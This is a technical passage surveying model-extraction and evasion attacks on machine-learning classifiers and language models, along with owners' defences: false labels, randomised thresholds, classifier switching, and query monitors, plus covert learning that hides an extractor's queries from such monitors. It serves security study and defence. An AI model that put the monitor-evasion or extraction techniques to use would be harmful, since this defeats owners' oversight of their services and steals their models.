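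This comparison serves as an equivalence query, much like Angluin's batches of random examples. Each added continuation covers a direction that the earlier ones did not. A table of rank d has only d directions, so continuations can be added only about d times for each position in the string, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem also implies a weak form of Kushilevitz and Mansour's result on learning Boolean functions from queries.

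The guarantee requires the average error of the approximation to fall quickly as the rank d increases, to at most 1/d^C for some large constant C. In the OLMo2-1b language model, Golowich and colleagues measured an average error that falls only as about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, increasing the rank from 5 to 500 reduces the error by about 37%, and halving the error takes 1,024 times the rank. The measurements also used prefixes and continuations of at most 20 tokens each. The theorem therefore does not yet apply to this model, although the structure it relies on is present.

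A simplified version of the algorithm produced readable but odd text when run on a small model trained on children's stories. One sentence about a baby bear reads, "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

Copying a deployed model with these guarantees would be harder still. A service that returns only text does not directly reveal the logits of every token, and a polynomial number of queries can still be enormous. Researchers have recovered individual parts of commercial models, and Liu and Moitra cite an attack that extracted one model's entire last weight matrix, which maps its internal state linearly to its logits. The earlier layers use attention, which combines information from different tokens through smooth functions, so an attacker cannot recover them just by looking for changes of slope.

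## What the attacker already knows and how the owner can answer

In the query-learning model, the learner knows only the concept class, and the oracle answers every query truthfully. Real attackers often have data like the owner's, which helps them choose queries, but they may not know which features the server computes from their inputs. Owners can return false labels or cut off customers whose queries look suspicious.

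### Data from the model's own distribution

Someone who copies a large image or text classifier usually sends it many inputs and trains a new model on the answers. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) tested how much the success of such attacks depends on the attacker's data and how much on the choice of queries. Their baseline attacker uses no query strategy and simply trains on the server's labels for a random subset of the owner's training inputs. They measured task accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and on MNLI, where the model judges how two sentences are logically related.

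| Share of the owner's training inputs | Copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Copy's accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| Owner's model, for comparison | 95.54% | 83.64% |

The researchers then trained copies on the same inputs with the correct labels from the data set instead of the server's. These copies were about as accurate as those trained on the server's labels and took about as long to train. Giving the attacker the model's full list of probabilities didn't help either, although confidence values make linear models far easier to copy. Shafran and colleagues conclude that once an attacker has some data from the model's own distribution, the model serves mainly as a source of labels.

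Attackers who lack such data can query the model with other inputs, such as photographs of house numbers. In the CIFAR-10 tests, these extra queries improved the copy's performance by up to 50% when the attacker had 1% of the training data, but by at most 1.4% when the attacker had half.

A copy can learn something about dogs from questions about house numbers. Shafran and colleagues explain why with a model that separates points in the plane by the line y = x, where all real inputs have x between 20 and 80. The attacker only has to find the slope, and can do so just as well from points outside that range. If the owner replaces the boundary beyond each end of the range with an unrelated line, an attacker who doesn't know where the real inputs lie has to estimate five numbers instead of one, because each new line has its own slope and intercept.

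To test this on real models, the researchers built a server that returned made-up predictions whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. Nearby inputs got the same made-up class, so the false answers looked as regular as the true ones. Attackers who relied on unrelated inputs did little better than the baseline attacker, who made no extra queries, and sometimes did worse. The effect was weaker for MNLI when the attacker sent real sentences or strings of real words, which resemble the model's usual inputs. Sending random images would not help much, since Shafran and colleagues estimate that only about one in ten million falls in the region where the CIFAR-10 model gives useful answers. The scheme would also mislead honest customers whenever the model was unsure about their inputs.

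The choice of queries can still matter a great deal when the attacker's data come from elsewhere. *Marich* (2023) describes an attack that used 1,863 images from a different collection of handwritten characters to copy a logistic regression that recognised handwritten digits with 90.82% accuracy. The paper's method of choosing images produced a copy with 73.98% accuracy, while a competing method reached 52.60% with the same number of queries. A test on language models in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) fits Shafran and colleagues' view better, because the copy learned nothing from prompts unrelated to the task.

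Prior data matter less when the model class is small and known. The algorithms for halfspaces need no real inputs, because the answer to any query, wherever it lies, narrows down the same few weights. Shafran and colleagues also leave out fidelity attacks, which need the model's own answers because an attacker cannot learn the model's mistakes from correct labels.

### Whether a copy costs less than labelled data

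An attacker who uses the server only for labels should compare its price with that of other sources. Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost $2,400, or $0.04 per label. One attack they consider needs no data because it generates images on which the copy and the model are likely to disagree. It takes 20 million queries, so it is cheaper than labelling the images only if a query costs less than $0.00012. It would cost $2,000 at the $0.0001 per prediction used in earlier examples, and $10,000 at the $0.0005 that Chandrasekaran and colleagues list for Microsoft's service.

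An attacker who already has 3,000 of the images breaks even at $0.80 per query. This figure makes the attack look better than it is, because it compares a copy trained on 3,000 images with a model trained on the whole set. In the tests above, even the copy trained on 10% of the data made more than four times as many mistakes as the original.

It is fairer to compare this with buying labels for the same 3,000 images, which would cost $120 at $0.04 each. The server would charge $0.30 at $0.0001 per prediction. Shafran and colleagues argue that the practical threat of extraction is often exaggerated because attackers bear costs comparable to the owner's. At these prices, their argument holds for an attacker with no data, but not for one who has suitable unlabelled inputs. The saving could be larger for medical images, which Shafran and colleagues expect to be more expensive to label.

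### Inputs the attacker cannot set directly

An attacker generally cannot run Lowd and Meek's line search with indirect queries, because the attacker submits raw inputs and the server computes the features from them, using a rule called a feature map. Even if the attacker knows the map, many of the feature vectors that the search needs may not correspond to any raw input.

Suppose the input is a single number x. The server computes the features x and x² and flags the input if 5x − x² exceeds 6, so the classifier is linear in its two features. At x = 2.5 the features are 2.5 and 6.25. A line search might raise the second feature to 7 and leave the first at 2.5, but no value of x has those features. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that Tramèr and colleagues overlooked this difficulty.

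Retraining avoids the problem because the attacker queries whole inputs and fits a copy to the labels. In the example, the server flags the inputs between 2 and 3. An attacker who finds one flagged input can locate both ends by binary search without learning that the server computed x². But the attacker is learning an interval instead of a halfspace. An attacker who doesn't know the map has to choose a hypothesis class broad enough to contain whatever the map and the classifier produce together.

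Searches for evading convex classifiers can also fail when the attacker doesn't know the feature map. Suppose a filter computes x² and flags values from 1 to 4. The flagged values of x² form a convex set, but the flagged values of x run from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, so neither the flagged nor the unflagged inputs form a convex set.

Some kernel support vector machines use infinitely many features, so an attacker cannot set them one by one. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' attack on these models generates random raw inputs, scores them with the current copy, and queries only the one closest to the copy's boundary. The scoring uses no queries, unlike a line search, which uses one at every step. On census data, the attack produced a copy with 98.2% accuracy after 48 queries, compared with 96.98% after 10,901 queries for an older retraining method. On the other three data sets, its copies were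 about 3 to 4 percentage points less accurate than the older method's.

### Random errors multiply the number of queries

The simplest way for an owner to interfere is to flip each label with a fixed probability ρ, independently for each query. An attacker running a binary search can respond by repeating each query and taking the majority answer.

Suppose 10% of answers are wrong. If the attacker repeats each query seven times and takes the majority answer, the result is wrong only when at least four of the seven answers are wrong, which happens 0.27% of the time. A ten-step search then takes 70 queries instead of 10 and fails less than 3% of the time. If 40% of answers are wrong, about 165 repetitions per step keep the search's risk of failure below 5%. Those 1,650 queries cost 16.5 cents at $0.0001 each.

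Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that this works for any class that an attacker can learn from truthful answers. If the original attack takes q queries and fails with probability at most δ, the attacker can tolerate flipped labels by making

(8 / (1 − 2ρ)²) · q · ln(q/δ)

queries, and the chance of failure at most doubles. The formula assumes that ρ is below 1/2. At 1/2 the answers are coin flips, which are as useless to honest customers as to the attacker.

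Algorithms designed for noise can need far fewer queries than the formula allows. For a halfspace with 64 features, Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed 900 truthful answers, or $0.09, to reduce the error in the weights to 0.0001. With 40% of labels flipped, a noise-tolerant algorithm reached the same precision with 36,546 queries, or $3.65, whereas the formula would allow about 1.9 million for δ = 0.025. The defence added $3.56 to the attacker's bill, while a customer who asked each question once would have got the wrong answer 40% of the time.

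An owner can make repeated queries useless by storing each answer and returning it whenever the same input is queried again. This helps little when features are numerical, since the attacker can query several slightly different inputs and take the majority of their labels. It protects better when inputs are strings of bits, because changing one bit may change the true label.

Owners can also train a model with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what the model reveals about any one training example. In tests reported in *Marich*, copies of models trained this way were about 2.3% to 7.4% less accurate than copies of ordinary models. Part of that loss may come from the original models being less accurate.

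### Errors concentrated near the boundary

Efficient query algorithms spend most of their queries near the boundary, so an owner can put the errors there and leave answers to clear cases unchanged. Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin, Xin Gao and Xiangliang Zhang proposed such a defence in 2014. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the owner learns a bell-shaped distribution of halfspaces, nearly all of them accurate, and draws a new one to answer each query. On 15 data sets, the attacker's error was typically about ten times as large as with a fixed model, with no notable loss of accuracy for customers.

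Suppose the owner of a threshold classifier draws the cutoff for each query from a bell curve with mean 0.37 and standard deviation 0.02, instead of fixing it at 0.37. An input of 0.5 still almost always gets a yes, but an input of 0.375, the third query in the earlier binary search, gets a yes only 60% of the time. As the search closes in on 0.37, the chance of a yes approaches 50%, and the number of repetitions needed for a reliable majority grows without limit. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran their noise-tolerant algorithm against this defence, about half the answers to its queries were wrong.

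An attacker can get around the defence by querying random inputs instead of searching for the cutoff. If the average cutoff is 0.37, about 63% of 10,000 random inputs between 0 and 1 will exceed it and get a yes. Subtracting the observed share of yes answers from 1 gives an estimate of the average cutoff that is typically off by about 0.005. No single answer near the boundary affects the estimate much, and the errors on either side cancel out.

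The method for halfspaces is similar. The attacker queries inputs that point in random directions, reverses each one labelled negative, and averages them all. The average points approximately along the weight vector because the components in other directions cancel out. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that this recovers the weights despite the defence, provided the owner's halfspaces do not vary too much.

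Averaging is slow, however, because the number of queries grows as 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε). The threshold example needs about 233,000 random inputs for a typical error of 0.001, which binary search achieves with 10 truthful answers. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' tests on halfspaces, an error of about 0.1 took up to 10,000 queries, or $1, and an error of about 0.001 took roughly 10 million, or $1,000. Without the defence, 900 queries were enough for an error of about 0.0001. The defence therefore makes a precise copy thousands of times more expensive, but it doesn't stop extraction.

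It gives less protection against evasion, because an evader can leave a small margin of safety. In the threshold example, suppose the filter flags every message that scores above the cutoff. A message that scores 0.31 is three standard deviations below the average cutoff and gets through 99.9% of the time. The spammer has to lower the score by an extra 0.06 but does not need to know the exact cutoff. False answers are also riskier for a filter than for a prediction service, because labeling a spam message as legitimate to confuse the spammer means delivering it.

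### Switching between classifiers

Vorobeychik and Li argue that if the owner can train a classifier efficiently, an attacker can easily copy it. Suppose an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal classifier in some class for any distribution of inputs. The owner runs it on correctly labelled data and deploys the result. The attacker then draws inputs from the same distribution, labels them with the deployed classifier, and runs the same algorithm. Since the deployed classifier is in the class, the best possible error on these labels is zero, so the algorithm can produce a copy as close to the deployed classifier as the attacker wants.

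This theorem doesn't require carefully chosen queries, but it does require inputs from the owner's distribution, which Shafran and colleagues found so valuable. In Vorobeychik and Li's tests on Enron emails, attackers copied both naive Bayes filters and support vector machines. The support vector machines were easier to copy, which Vorobeychik and Li attribute largely to the better learning algorithm.

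They present the theorem as a broad generalisation of earlier results on ACRE learning and a practical way to tell which classifiers are easy to evade. But it guarantees only a copy with low average error on ordinary inputs, and the earlier example of a classifier with two unflagged inputs shows that such a copy may not help an evader at all.

They also studied owners who choose at random between two classifiers for each input. Suppose the classifiers disagree on a share Δ of inputs and the owner uses the first with probability p. An attacker who fits a single copy to the answers does best by copying the classifier used more often. The copy then disagrees with the server on a share Δ · min(p, 1 − p) of inputs, which is 3% when Δ = 6% and p = 1/2. Because Δ is at most the sum of the two classifiers' error rates, the protection fades as they improve. This happened in the Enron tests when the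 owner used more training data.

The best choice of p is usually either 0 or 1/2. Raising p from 0 to 1/2 makes the copy steadily worse, but it also makes the owner use the less accurate classifier more often. Both effects are proportional to p, so the one that matters more to the owner is the same at every value up to 1/2. Suppose the two classifiers have error rates of 5% and 3% and disagree on 6% of inputs. The owner should then choose between them with equal probability if hindering the copy gets more than a quarter of the weight in the decision, and otherwise always use the more accurate one.

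Vorobeychik and Li reach similar conclusions about attacks on the classifiers themselves. In a targeted attack, the attacker finds an input that evades one of the two classifiers. The attack succeeds whenever the owner uses that classifier, and with probability 1 − Δ when the owner uses the other. The owner's best strategy is to choose each classifier with equal probability, which limits the attacker's success rate to 1 − Δ/2, or 97% in the example. Against indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of inputs, the owner should usually use only the more accurate classifier.

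The targeted result assumes the attacker aims at only one classifier. Vorobeychik and Li acknowledge that an attacker who knows enough to find an input that evades both classifiers will always succeed. Membership queries can help find such an input. A message that only one of the two classifiers flags gets through ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024, so repeated tests soon show which messages evade both.

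### Watching for suspicious queries

An owner can also answer truthfully but cut off customers who appear to be copying the model. Many query algorithms are easy to recognise. For example, Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm sends pairs of inputs that agree on every feature after the first k. In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) asked whether a learner can hide what it is doing from someone who sees every query and every answer.

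A learning algorithm is covert if a simulator, given only random labelled examples of the concept, could produce a fake record of queries and answers that no efficient program can distinguish from a real one. An observer who sees the real record therefore learns no more than it could from random examples. The learner gains more because it also knows the private random choices behind its queries. Covert learning is useful only for concepts that are easy to learn with queries but hard to learn from random examples. If random examples were enough, the observer could learn the concept too.

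Noisy parities are a standard case. The concept is a secret set of positions in a string of n bits, and the label shows whether the string has an odd number of 1s in those positions. If all labels are correct, the learner can find the set from random examples by solving linear equations. If some labels are wrong, no efficient method is known, and the Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) assumption states that none exists. Membership queries make the problem easy again. For each position, the learner sends a string with a 1 only in that position and repeats the query to average out the noise, which shows whether the position is in the set.

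Canetti and Karchmer proved that covert learning is possible for noisy parities if LPN remains hard when only one label in √n is wrong, which is 1% of labels for strings of 10,000 bits. They also gave an efficient covert learner for decision trees of polynomial size with uniformly random inputs, under the stronger assumption that LPN is hard even for subexponential-time algorithms. The learner's output is nearly as accurate as the best such tree, even if the hidden function is not a small tree.

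*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) analyses observational defences, which examine the distribution of a customer's queries. Such a defence is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and stops them from copying the model. A defence with both properties could in principle be provably secure, because it would restrict attackers to what they could learn from random examples, and many classes are believed to be hard to learn that way.

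The main theorem is that, if the subexponential LPN assumption holds, no polynomial-time observational defence can have both properties for models that polynomial-size decision trees can compute. Such a defence cannot tell a covert learner's queries from those of an honest customer with random inputs, so if it accepts the customer, it must also accept the attacker.

Some monitors may still work in practice despite the theorem. In Canetti and Karchmer's result for trees, the disguised queries look like uniformly random strings, which would stand out among real emails or photographs. Karchmer extended covert learning to other distributions in which the features are independent, but only for functions that depend on a logarithmic number of features. The features of real inputs are seldom independent. Even a polynomial number of queries may be too many to be practical against a particular tree.

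In *Locally Covert Learning*, Holmgren and Jawale (2023) consider a weaker form of secrecy. The learner divides its queries among k servers and hides the concept from any k − 1 of them, even if those servers share their records. Their algorithm learns functions with few nonzero Fourier coefficients. It would not hide an attack from an owner who sees the queries to all k servers. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) extends the covert model to learners that use remote quantum computers and data.

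Canetti and Karchmer also considered an intermediary who changes the answers. Their verifiable version guarantees that the learner will, with high probability, either notice the tampering or still obtain a good hypothesis. To check the answers, the learner needs random examples whose labels the intermediary has not altered. A customer who can get labels only from the owner's server has no such examples, so the guarantee does not protect an extraction attacker from an owner who lies.

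These theorems concern extraction. Monitors designed to stop evasion usually check instead for a series of very similar queries, as when an attacker keeps adjusting one image. The owner stores past queries and flags a new one if it is too close to an earlier one. A looser definition of "too close" catches more attacks but also flags more honest customers who submit similar inputs. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda et al.) derives upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of these monitors and analyses how the trade-off with false alarms affects an attacker's progress.
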